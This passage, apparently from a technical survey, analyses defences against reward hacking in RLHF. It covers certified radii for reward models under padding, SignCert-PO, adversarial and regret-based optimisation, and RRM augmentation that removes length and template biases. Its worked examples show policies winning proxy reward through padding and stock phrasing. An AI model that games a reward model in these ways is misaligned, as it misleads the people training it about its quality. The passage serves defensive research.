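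Their summary table counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so padding falls under deletions, where the limits are 6 and 63 tokens. The limits in the row for insertions, 21 and 229 tokens, apply to an attacker who cuts text out. If the attacker may mix insertions, deletions and substitutions, the limits are 5 and 59.

The difficulty is what remains for the reward model to read. For a 300-token response:

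| Deletion rate | Tokens left on average | Draws with nothing left | Added tokens certified, μ = 0.95 | Added tokens certified, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | about 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 30 | about 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 15 | about 0% | 12 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% | 63 | 68 |
| 0.995 | 1.5 | 22% | 128 | 138 |

Even when every sample gives the same preference, the deletion rate limits the certified radius, whereas under Gaussian smoothing the radius grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1. At a deletion rate of 0.9, the radius is too small to cover the roughly nine tokens of "Great question! Let's break this down." At 0.99, it covers a short closing paragraph, but the reward model has to choose between answers after seeing about three tokens of each, and the short correct Moon answer would usually be deleted entirely.

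The bound also rules out a useful certificate against a doubling in length. To cover at least $n$ tokens added to an $n$-token response, $d^n$ must exceed one half. More than half the draws then delete the whole original response and carry no information about its content. Reinforcement learning can easily add that much text. Singhal and colleagues saw responses on WebGPT grow from 100 to 230 tokens. Covering that growth at $\mu = 0.95$ would take a deletion rate of about 0.995, which would delete all of a 100-token answer in 61% of draws.

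Even a large radius would have a drawback, because the proof treats all added tokens the same. If no 63 added tokens can change the ranking, then neither can 63 tokens of useful explanation or a sentence that corrects the error. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem for word substitution, noting that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a classifier that provably ignores every one-word change must get one of them wrong. A certificate specific to padding would need a formal definition of text that adds nothing, which the deletion argument does not provide.

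Templates pose a further problem because they often rearrange text as well as add to it. A stock opening or closing summary only inserts text, but recasting a paragraph as a list may also remove connecting words and reorder sentences. Moving a ten-word sentence takes up to ten deletions and ten insertions, so one harmless rearrangement can use up all the edits the certificate allows.

### Radii achieved on real text

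Deletion smoothing works well for malicious software because the files are large. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of 137 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, with accuracy a few points below the unprotected detector's. The radius was about 0.06% of the file size, which suggests typical files of around 250,000 bytes. After losing 99.5% of its bytes, such a file still has more than 1,000 for the detector to examine.

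Ordinary text leaves less room. *CERT-ED* applied the method to five English classification tasks, deleting whole words and retraining the classifier on the shortened texts:

| Task | Mean length in words | Deletion rate | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 2 |
| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 2 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 6 |
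| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 8 |

A deletion rate of 90% can certify at most six edits, so the spam and LUN classifiers had already reached the limit. Spam and unreliable news can be recognized from many words scattered across the text. Sentiment can depend on a single "not", which may be why the film reviews have a smaller radius and lost the most accuracy. Judging which of two answers is correct is probably more like classifying film reviews than detecting spam.

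*AdaptDel* lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, since long texts can lose a larger share of their words before the classifier fails. The simple padding proof then needs a correction, because even when all the added tokens are deleted, the remaining tokens are still deleted at the rate for the longer text. Huang and colleagues handle this by finding the worst classifier consistent with the observed vote. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In *CERT-ED*, a radius of eight words covers about $10^{55}$ texts, or nearly seven orders of magnitude per word, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude adds only four or five words to the radius.

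*RS-Del* also deletes larger units by grouping bytes into machine instructions, and a reward model could similarly group tokens into sentences or paragraphs. With sentences deleted at a rate of 0.8 and $\mu = 0.95$, the formula covers two added sentences of any length, but a 15-sentence answer keeps only about three of its sentences. This is the most promising variant for a long closing summary, though the guarantee holds only if the added text doesn't change how the original text is split into sentences.

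The other option is an uneven voting rule. Huang and colleagues required stronger evidence before calling a file harmless, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. Similarly, a comparison between responses could let the first response keep its win unless the second takes more than 90% of the draws. At $d = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, this raises the padding limit from 6 tokens to 21. But the rule has to favour one side in advance, and in most preference pairs either response might be the padded one, so it would better suit comparisons against a fixed reference answer.

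### Certificates for language models that give verdicts

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a text-level certificate for a reward model, though one would be easy to miss in a field that publishes this quickly. The closest results certify language models used to judge other questions.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to decide whether a user's request is harmful. They randomly mask tokens or replace them with random ones, then prove how many token substitutions the detector's verdict can withstand, which is the certified radius. Averaged over 50 harmful requests, the radius ranged from 1.00 tokens for a detector built on Vicuna-7B to 2.02 for one built on GPT-4o.

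In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, appended 20 copies of a filler string and smoothed everything after those ten tokens. For a detector built on Llama-3-8B, the average radius was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These radii count tokens overwritten within a region of fixed length, so they do not cover an appended passage of arbitrary length. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees exclude insertions and deletions.

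The figures also depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if the average score over noisy copies reaches 0.000046, which for a yes-or-no detector means about one flagged copy in 22,000. By the masking formula, when masking hides 10% of tokens, even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original request is guaranteed a score of only $0.1^m$ after $m$ substitutions. That score stays above the threshold for up to four substitutions but falls below one half after the first. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six configurations, the mean radius fell to zero.

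A detector that rarely flags harmless requests by chance can reasonably use a low threshold. For a reward margin, though, a win for either response matters equally, so the natural threshold is one half. GPT-4o's radius of two tokens as a safety detector is therefore not evidence that it could achieve the same radius when choosing between two answers.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how many tokens in a request could be replaced before its harmful meaning might disappear. Their own annotations gave an average of 2.12, which left little room for larger certified radii on these short requests. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best certified radius rose only to 6.84.

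Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify a model that writes free text about an image. They add noise to the image, let the model answer each time, and have a second language model sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. The second model sometimes errs. If it confuses the two classes equally often, at a known rate ε, and $\bar q$ is the lower bound computed from its verdicts, the corrected bound is

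$$\bar p = \frac{\bar q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\bar q = 0.9$ and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.94. The correction raises the bound because symmetric errors move a clear majority closer to an even split. For the same reason, Seferis and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected bound is safe whenever ε is below one half.

A judge with a length bias would break the assumption, because its mistakes favour one side. Suppose it wrongly credits the winning class in 20% of the cases that belong to the other class and never makes the reverse error. An observed rate of 90% then corresponds to a true rate of 87.5%, so the supposedly safe bound is too high. The method's noise also applies only to images, and Seferis and colleagues leave changes to words and characters for future work.

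### Does a certificate make a model more secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They mainly object that a radius measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, whether or not the current answer is right. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a large radius. In their extreme example, a classifier returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input, so every input is certified even though the output carries no information about the input.

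Certified accuracy is a good reply to this objection when the data is labelled. Cohen and colleagues report this figure, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies to a given radius. The constant classifier would do badly on it. Preference pairs have labels, so a developer could compute the same figure on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses for testing. During training, however, the policy writes new responses that nobody has labelled, so the objection still holds there, as it did for the padded Moon answer.

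Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker need not limit changes by the distance measure the defender chose. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 does not cover some changes that move each coordinate by barely more than 0.01. An attacker who pads a response exploits the same mismatch, because adding even a few words puts the text outside every embedding ball.

They accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but expect that calling it a guarantee will lead users to neglect other defences. To the suggestion that certificates are for specialists who understand the limits, they answer that other people will eventually rely on the systems too. Both answers are predictions about how people behave, and the paper doesn't measure whether certificates have made developers careless. There is better historical evidence for the case in favour of certificates.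 *RS-Del* reports that attackers broke six of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference months before it took place.

A last objection is that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. In reinforcement learning, the policy takes the attacker's place, and normally only the scores affect its training. The radius could help it only if a developer built the radius into the reward.

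## Certifying the direction of a training update

Ono and colleagues build a radius into training with Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), which certifies the sign of a response's advantage against changes to the reward model's head weights $w$. The certificate holds with certainty if the head is linear and the feature vectors stay fixed. Padding a response changes its feature vectors, so the certificate does not cover padding.

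### How far the head can move

Write $h_j$ for the feature vector of response $j$, $\bar h$ for the average vector of its group, and $v_j = h_j - \bar h$ for its feature deviation. The constant $b$ cancels in the advantage, which leaves

$$A_j(w) = w \cdot v_j.$$

Changing the weights from $w$ to $w + \delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta \cdot v_j$. Of all changes with a given length $\tau$, the one that reduces a positive advantage most points directly against $v_j$, and it takes off $\tau\lVert v_j\rVert$. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.) The advantage reaches zero when $\tau\lVert v_j\rVert = |A_j|$, so the sign-preservation radius is

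$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

For a negative advantage the argument is the same with the direction reversed.

In the Moon example, the correct answer has an advantage of −0.19 when grouped with the padded one. Its feature deviation, (0.3, −0.9, −0.5), has length 1.07, so the radius is 0.18. The weight vector has length 2.15, so a change of about 8% of that length could reverse the advantage's sign. If we group the correct answer with the bare wrong one instead, its advantage is 0.60, its deviation is (0.3, 0, 0), and its radius is 2.0. The response and the reward model are the same in both cases. The radius therefore depends on the group as well as the response, and resampling the group changes it.

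Adding Gaussian noise to the head and applying the randomized-smoothing formula gives the same radius. Because the head is linear, the probability that the noise preserves the sign has an exact expression, so no sampling is needed.

The formula applies to Dr. GRPO. The radius also holds for the original GRPO, because its extra division leaves every sign unchanged, but the weights derived below do not apply to it. PPO has a separate advantage for each token, so a single response can have both positive and negative advantages, and Ono and colleagues offer only an approximation for this case. In every case, the certificate covers the number that multiplies a response's term in the update. The response's probability could still move in the opposite direction, because the terms for other responses change the same network.

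### From the radius to a weight

SignCert-PO uses the radius to decide how much each response should count. Suppose the true head lies somewhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of the learned one. For each response, take the head in that ball that most weakens its advantage, or reverses it if the ball is large enough. The resulting worst-case advantage is

$$\tilde A_j = \rho_j A_j, \qquad \rho_j = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

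The method subtracts $\varepsilon\lVert v_j\rVert$ from the magnitude of the advantage, and the advantage changes sign if the result is negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this correction does what a developer would want in the Moon example. The correct answer's advantage against the padded one goes from −0.19 to +0.35, and the padded answer's goes from +0.19 to −0.35. Against the bare wrong answer, the correct answer's advantage drops only from 0.60 to 0.45.

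One training step runs as follows.

1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt in the batch ($K = 8$ in the main experiments).
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the last-layer feature vectors, which scoring produces anyway.
3. Compute each response's advantage, feature deviation and radius.
4. Set $\varepsilon$ to a chosen quantile $q$ of all the radii in the batch.
5. Multiply each advantage by its weight $\rho_j$ and update the policy.

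The method requires neither a second reward model nor the first one's training data, so a developer can use it with a reward model downloaded from someone else.

Step 4 changes what $\varepsilon$ means. Suppose a batch holds ten responses with radii 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and $q$ places $\varepsilon$ at 0.4. The weights are then:

| Radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
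| Weight | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If every radius were ten times larger, $\varepsilon$ would be too, and the weights would not change. The weights therefore depend only on how the responses' radii compare with one another, and the absolute size that makes a radius a certificate is lost. With $q = 0.4$, roughly 40% of the responses in each batch get a negative weight, however good or bad the reward model is. Ono and colleagues tried six values of $q$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

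The proof does not justify the negative weights. A radius below $\varepsilon$ means that some head in the ball would reverse the sign, but the learned head is also in the ball, and the proof does not show that the reversed sign is more likely to be right. Setting these weights to zero would drop the doubtful responses. Ono and colleagues leave them negative, so the update pushes these responses in the direction opposite to their score. The effect is largest when the advantage is close to zero. For a response with a feature deviation of length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an advantage of +0.01 becomes −0.49, and one of −0.01 becomes +0.49.

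### The radius measures an angle

Since $A_j = w \cdot v_j$, the length of the feature deviation cancels out of the radius:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|w \cdot v_j|}{\lVert v_j\rVert} = \lVert w\rVert\,|\cos(w, v_j)|.$$

The radius depends on how closely the deviation aligns with the head's weights. Doubling a response's deviation without changing its direction doubles the advantage but leaves the radius unchanged. The radius reaches its maximum, $\lVert w\rVert$, when a response differs from its group only in the direction the head rewards most.

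If a response differs from its group in only one feature, its radius is the size of that feature's weight. The correct and the bare wrong Moon answers differ only in correctness, which has a weight of 2, so the radius was 2.0. If the only difference is length, the radius is the size of the weight on length, so SignCert-PO will reverse a length bonus smaller than $\varepsilon$ per unit and keep part of any larger one.

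A small example shows both outcomes. Suppose the features are quality and length, and a group contains four responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). Their average is zero, so each vector is also its own deviation from the average. We compare two reward models with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Head weights (quality, length) | Response | Advantage | Radius | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
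|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | Good (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Long (0, 4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| (0.4, 1) | Good (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| | Long (0, 4) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The values for the bad and short responses are the same as in these rows, with the signs reversed. The first reward model has a mild length bias, which outweighs quality only because the long response is so long, and the correction removes it. The second has learned length more strongly than quality. Its long response keeps a positive advantage of 2, and the good response, which plain Dr. GRPO would have made more likely, now becomes less likely. Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because reversing the sign of the long response's advantage takes a value above 1, and any value above 0.4 already reverses the good response's. Choosing $\varepsilon$ by quantile doesn't help either,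 because the good response has the smaller radius.

A large certified radius means that the update would keep its sign despite errors of up to that size in the reward head's weights. A bias that the head has learned strongly can therefore have a large radius too, because a reward model that gives length a large weight will still reward length after a small change to that weight.

### Do verbose and templated responses get small radii?

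Ono and colleagues suggest in an appendix that verbose and template-like responses that score well through spurious correlations often have a small radius. They list two reasons for a small radius: a small advantage, or a large feature deviation that marks the response as an outlier. They argue that these responses often have a large deviation because they lie in "sharp, high-norm feature directions".

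By the identity above, the deviation must be large and lie mostly in directions that don't affect the head's output. This can happen in the Pythia 1B reward model from their experiments (Pythia is a family of open language models), which has 2,048 features. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A response that is strange in ways unrelated to the score would therefore have a tiny radius, and it could still have a fairly large advantage if it were strange enough. But a response that scores well because it is long gets its advantage from the alignment between its deviation and the head, and that alignment also raises its radius.

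The correction also depends on how the network encodes length. Multiplying the length feature by ten in the table's second reward model and dividing its weight by ten leaves every score unchanged, but reduces the long response's radius from 1.0 to 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correction then changes the long response's advantage from 4 to −4 and leaves the good response at +0.2. Under the original encoding, the same $\varepsilon$ leaves the long response at 3.2. Two reward models that agree on every score can therefore give opposite updates. The appendix's claim amounts to a guess that real networks store verbosity and template style as large feature values with small weights. This is plausible, since a feature with a wide range needs only a small weight to affect the score, but it has to be measured.

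The closest measurement in the same paper suggests the opposite. Ono and colleagues sorted responses from a Reddit summarisation run into ten groups by weight and compared the average advantage and average feature deviation across them. The size of the advantage varied strongly between groups, while the feature deviation varied comparatively little. The responses with the lowest weights were the ones on which the reward model was nearly undecided, and the high-scoring outliers described in the appendix did not dominate.

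They also replaced the radius with one that depends only on the advantage. On Pythia 1B, this simpler version kept about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain in win rate over Dr. GRPO, so the feature deviation contributes something, but most of the benefit comes from giving less weight to responses with advantages near zero. Neither test sorts responses by length or template style. The summaries were also limited to 53 tokens, which leaves little room for padding, so the claim remains open for long answers.

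### Why the eight-action example works

Ono and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among eight actions, each with a fixed vector of six features. Actions 1 to 3 are good and actions 4 to 6 are bad, and these six use only the first three features. Actions 7 and 8 are the hacking actions and use only the last three. The proxy and true reward models both put a weight of 1.0 on each of the first three features. On the last three, the proxy's weight is 0.4 and the true weight is −0.1.

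The hacking actions have the highest proxy advantages in the group but are harmful under the true reward. Dr. GRPO ends up choosing them, and the true reward collapses. SignCert-PO gives the hacking actions low weights and reaches the highest true reward of the three methods compared.

The weights explain this result. Ignoring the group average, an action that uses only the last three features can have a radius of at most $0.4\sqrt{3} = 0.69$, while one that uses only the first three can reach $\sqrt{3} = 1.73$. The hacking actions score highly because their feature values are large enough to make up for the smaller weight. The first reward model in the table above is an example of the same case, with its mild bias and very long response. If the proxy's weights were reversed, with 1.0 on the hacking features and 0.4 on the honest ones, the hacking actions could have the larger radii and the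 method would tend to protect them.

The example therefore assumes that the proxy has learned real quality more strongly than the spurious feature. This may hold on most prompts for a reward model with good preference accuracy. The assumption is less safe when length dominates the scores, as it did in the WebGPT reward model that Singhal and colleagues studied.

### Errors outside the head

The proof lets only the head change, but training a reward model normally adjusts the whole network, and Ono and colleagues trained theirs that way. They compare three places where the error could be:

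| What changes | Radius | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Head weights | $\lvert A_j\rvert / \lVert v_j\rVert$ | Angle between deviation and head |
| Features | $\lvert A_j\rvert / \lVert w\rVert$ | Size of the advantage |
| All parameters $\theta$ (first-order) | $\lvert A_j\rvert / \lVert\nabla_\theta A_j\rVert$ | Sensitivity of the whole network |

The feature radius divides every advantage by the same number, so it ranks responses by advantage alone. (The exact version includes a factor for the group size, which changes the radius by a few per cent when $K = 8$.) The feature radius does for advantages what the last-layer radius does for reward margins, and both need a bound on how far padding moves the features, which is still missing. The feature radius also favours strongly rewarded length even more directly than the head radius does.

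For the whole network, the calculation replaces the advantage with its straight-line approximation near the current parameters $\theta$. The gradient then splits into a part from the head and a part from the layers below it:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta A_j\rVert^2 = \lVert v_j\rVert^2 + (\text{sensitivity to the lower layers})^2.$$

The second term is never negative, so the full-parameter radius can be at most as large as the head radius. Ono and colleagues present this as a link between the two. The link is mathematically valid, but it cannot certify the whole network, because that requires a lower bound on the full-parameter radius and the head radius is an upper bound. For example, a response with an advantage of 1 and a feature deviation of length 2 has a head radius of 0.5. If its sensitivity to the lower layers is 20, its full-parameter radius is about 0.05, so a change one tenth the size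 of the certified one, spread over the whole network, could reverse the sign.

The full-parameter figure is not a certificate either, because it ignores curvature, so the true flip could come sooner or later than the linear approximation predicts. Computing it also requires a separate gradient through the reward model for every response, and Ono and colleagues ran out of memory doing this even for relatively small models.

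They have evidence that the head radius puts responses in roughly the right order. For 500 prompts with eight summaries each, they added random noise to all of the reward model's parameters and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between this frequency and the head radius was 0.72, or 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings instead. SignCert-PO uses only relative radii, so it depends mostly on a good ordering. Some of the agreement is expected, however, because an advantage near zero flips easily under any kind of noise. Random noise is also a weaker test than the worst case, and it does not imitate the systematic errors that biased preference data produce.

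### One adversary for every response

SignCert-PO assumes a different worst-case head for each response, although the reward model has only one head and it can be wrong in only one way at a time. A more standard approach chooses a single worst head for all responses together. Let $m$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The head that most reduces the average score is then

$$w - \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert},$$

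and training uses this one altered head for every response.

The vector $m$ contains everything the policy does, good and bad, so the correction can also penalize improvements. Take the first reward model from the table, with weights (1, 0.4), and suppose the policy has moved equally towards quality and length. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the altered weights are about (0.65, 0.05). This nearly removes the length bonus, but it also removes about a third of the reward for quality, because the policy improved. Ono and colleagues call this uniform pessimism. The correction varies somewhat between responses, depending on how far each one points along $m$, but it does not depend on whether a response's sign is fragile. Applying the single adversary to advantages instead of scores achieves nothing, because the advantages in a group add up to zero under any head, so their worst-case sum is also zero.

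The main earlier method of this kind is Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. It replaces the round ball of possible heads with an ellipsoid shaped by the reward model's training data. From the feature vectors $h_i$ of all the training responses it builds the matrix

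$$M = \lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty of a new response with features $h$ is $b\sqrt{h^{\top} M^{-1} h}$, where $b$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. This is small when the training data contained many responses with similar features and large when they contained few. The theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, and in practice Zhang and colleagues tune $b$ like any other setting, so the ellipsoid no longer comes with a known probability of containing the true head.

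AdvPO then maximises the policy's score under the worst head in the ellipsoid, measured relative to a set of reference responses. If $g$ is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the references, the corrected score of a response is

$$r(x,y) - b\,\frac{h^{\top} M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}}.$$

The references change what the adversary can attack. A feature that the policy shares with them cancels out of $g$ and is not penalized. If the references are good and concise, $g$ will point towards length as soon as the policy starts padding its answers, but if they are as long as the policy's answers, the correction will not account for length.

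Zhang and colleagues added the references because the method could otherwise be too pessimistic, and their comparison supports this on one dataset. GPT-4 and human annotators preferred the version with references on 74% of Reddit summaries and the version without on 17%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the references varied in quality, the figures were 36.5% and 30.5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their shared adversary is less pessimistic than penalising each response for its own uncertainty, while Ono and colleagues criticise a shared adversary as uniformly pessimistic. Both claims can be true because the criticism concerns where the penalty falls, not its total size. Suppose two responses have features (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Separate adversaries can lower each reward by $3\varepsilon$, but a single adversary cannot lower the average, because whatever it removes from one reward it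 adds to the other. In general, a shared adversary never removes more in total than separate adversaries do, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their own version is more conservative.

AdvPO also has difficulty correcting a well-learned length bias. Preference data contain many long and short responses, so $M$ is large in the direction of length and the uncertainty in that direction is small. A response ten times longer than usual has ten times the uncertainty from length, but with a linear head it also gets ten times the length bonus, so the penalty remains the same small fraction of the bonus.

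### Regret in place of value

A third paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), keeps the shared adversary but has it perturb the scores themselves. "Distributionally robust" means prepared for the worst among a set of plausible reward distributions, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far such a distribution lies from the learned reward. Only average scores affect the result, so the implemented version uses a simpler set in which, for each prompt, the adversary may change the scores of the possible responses by a total of at most $\delta$.

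Standard robust optimisation maximises the policy's worst-case score. If the policy gives response $i$ a probability of $\pi_i$ and the proxy gives it a score of $r_i$, that worst case is

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i,$$

because the adversary does most damage by spending its whole budget on the most likely response. The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is and ignores which response it favours. A policy can reduce the penalty by spreading its probability evenly, whatever the scores are.

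Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead, which is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same altered scores. The adversary now raises the score of a single response that the policy neglects, and the worst case is

$$\delta + \max_i\,(r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i r_i.$$

An attacker gains most by targeting a response that has a high score and a low probability. To reduce this vulnerability, the policy gives some probability to responses with scores close to the highest and the rest to the top-scoring response.

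The Moon scores show the difference. The padded answer scored 2.50, the correct one 2.12 and the bare wrong one 0.92. With $\delta = 1$, the best policies are:

| Objective | Padded | Correct | Bare wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as the worst-case-score policy's. The regret policy keeps more probability on the responses that the proxy ranks first. In the Moon example, the proxy ranks the padded answer first, so the condition fails, and the regret policy gives the correct answer less probability than the worst-case-score policy does. Both policies still do better than trusting the proxy completely.

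In the experiments, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The regret method's gold score peaked at 1.43 above the starting policy, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for the worst-case score method, averaged over five runs with a half-billion-parameter policy. The worst-case method did worse than GRPO, which has no protection, and this is good evidence that too much pessimism hurts performance. The practical algorithm gives a bonus to high-scoring responses with low probability and increases $\delta$ as the policy moves away from its starting point. It estimates the bonus from a small sample of responses, so the exact worst-case formula does not apply to the trained policy.

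### The Bayesian version

An alternative to assuming a worst case is to estimate how probable a sign error is. Ono and colleagues sketch this with a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty about the head as a bell curve centred on the learned weights. Let $u_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in training pair $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred one. The inverse of the bell curve's covariance matrix is

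$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i u_i^{\top} + \lambda I.$$

The advantage then has a standard deviation of $s_j = \sqrt{v_j^{\top}H^{-1}v_j}$, and its sign is wrong with probability $\Phi(-z_j)$, where $z_j = |A_j|/s_j$. This probability is about 2.3% at $z_j = 2$. $z_j$ is also a sign-preservation radius if we measure changes to the head in units of the uncertainty that $H$ describes. Averaging the advantage over the bell curve gives the original advantage. Unlike SignCert-PO, this version needs the reward model's training data.

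When annotators favor a format, the calculated chance of a sign error can be close to zero for an update that only rewards that format. A bonus of 0.64 reproduces the Skywork annotators' 65.5% preference for lists. Suppose a dataset had 10,000 pairs in which only one response had a list, with lists as the only feature. Each pair would contribute $0.655 \times 0.345 = 0.226$ to $H$, for a total of about 2,260, so the bonus would have a standard deviation of 0.021. A response that differed from its group only by having a list would then have a $z_j$ of about 30, and the calculated chance of a sign error would be practically zero. The calculation correctly reflects the annotators' preference for lists, but it doesn't show whether the lists made the answers better. More pairs from the same annotators would only make the estimate of the bonus more precise.

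## Changing the training pairs so that length and templates stop predicting the winner

A developer can change the bonus for lists by adding training pairs of a different kind. Take 1,000 of the Skywork pairs in which only one response has a list, keep lists as the only feature, and count a tie as half a win for each side. The bonus then depends on what a developer adds:

| Added pairs | Win rate of lists | Bonus for a list |
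|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 pairs that match on lists | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 ties between a list and plain text | 57.8% | 0.31 |
| 310 pairs in which the list loses | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 pairs in which the list loses | 32.8% | −0.72 |

Pairs in which both responses have a list, or neither does, have no effect on the bonus. Ties shrink it but never remove it. Pairs in which the list loses can remove it, but too many of them turn it into a penalty. (A real network fits many features at once, so matched pairs can also help indirectly by teaching it to rely on content.)

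### Borrowing responses from other prompts

In *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) build corrective pairs without naming any spurious feature in advance. Several later methods use RRM as a baseline.

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a quality signal $S$, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The two responses alone determine an artefact signal $A$, which covers length, formatting, stock openings and anything else a reader could notice without seeing the prompt. The preference label should depend only on $S$, so the graph should have no arrow from $A$ to the label.

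Ordinary preference data may not show whether that arrow exists. Suppose the better response is always longer by a matching amount, so that $A = S$ in every pair. A reward model that computes $2S$ then makes the same predictions as one that computes $2A$, and nothing in the data favours the one based on quality. To separate the two signals, Liu and colleagues need pairs in which $A$ varies and quality does not follow it. They make these from the existing data:

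1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gets two random partner examples.
2. Collect six responses: the example's own two and the four from its partners.
3. Form all 15 possible pairs under the example's own prompt. One of them is the original pair, which keeps its label.
4. In the eight pairs that set an own response against a borrowed one, mark the own response as the winner, even if annotators had rejected it.
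5. Mark the six pairs of borrowed responses as ties.

Suppose one prompt asks about the Moon and its partner prompt asks how to bake bread. Under the Moon prompt, a short wrong answer about the Moon now beats a neatly formatted bread recipe, and a bulleted recipe ties with a plain one.

The augmentation balances the features because each response now wins about as often as it loses. Originally, each preferred response has one win and no losses. After the augmentation it has five wins, one from the original pair and four against borrowed responses, and four losses from the times other prompts borrow it. A rejected response ends up with four wins and five losses. Suppose a stock opening appears in 10% of preferred responses and in no rejected ones. In the new data it appears in 5.6% of winners and 4.4% of losers, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 1.1. The gap in average length also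 shrinks ninefold, as does the gap in any other property that a response keeps when it moves to a new prompt.

Most of the new pairs are too easy for the network to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore run an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2, which expands the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Because the filter selects pairs that the ordinary model predicts poorly, it can reverse the original bias rather than just remove it. This may be why preferred responses, which were longer on average than rejected ones in the original data, are shorter on average in the new data.

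The reward model in these experiments, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better. It gives no separate score to each response, so the radii computed from reward margins don't carry over to it directly. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, though not in every category:

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
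|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that spurious features matter less in mathematics and code. That would explain flat reasoning scores better than it explains a four-point drop.

The policies improved more than the accuracy did. With best-of-64 sampling, average response length fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often a judge would prefer the responses if length played no part, rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. With DPO, this win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, rose from 7.27 to 8.31. The ties contributed little, since a version without them reached 51.7% and 8.44.

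Liu and colleagues also planted a bias to see whether the method would remove it. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM, and then put the same opening on a random share of candidate responses. Best-of-N selected responses with the opening less often when it used the RRM.

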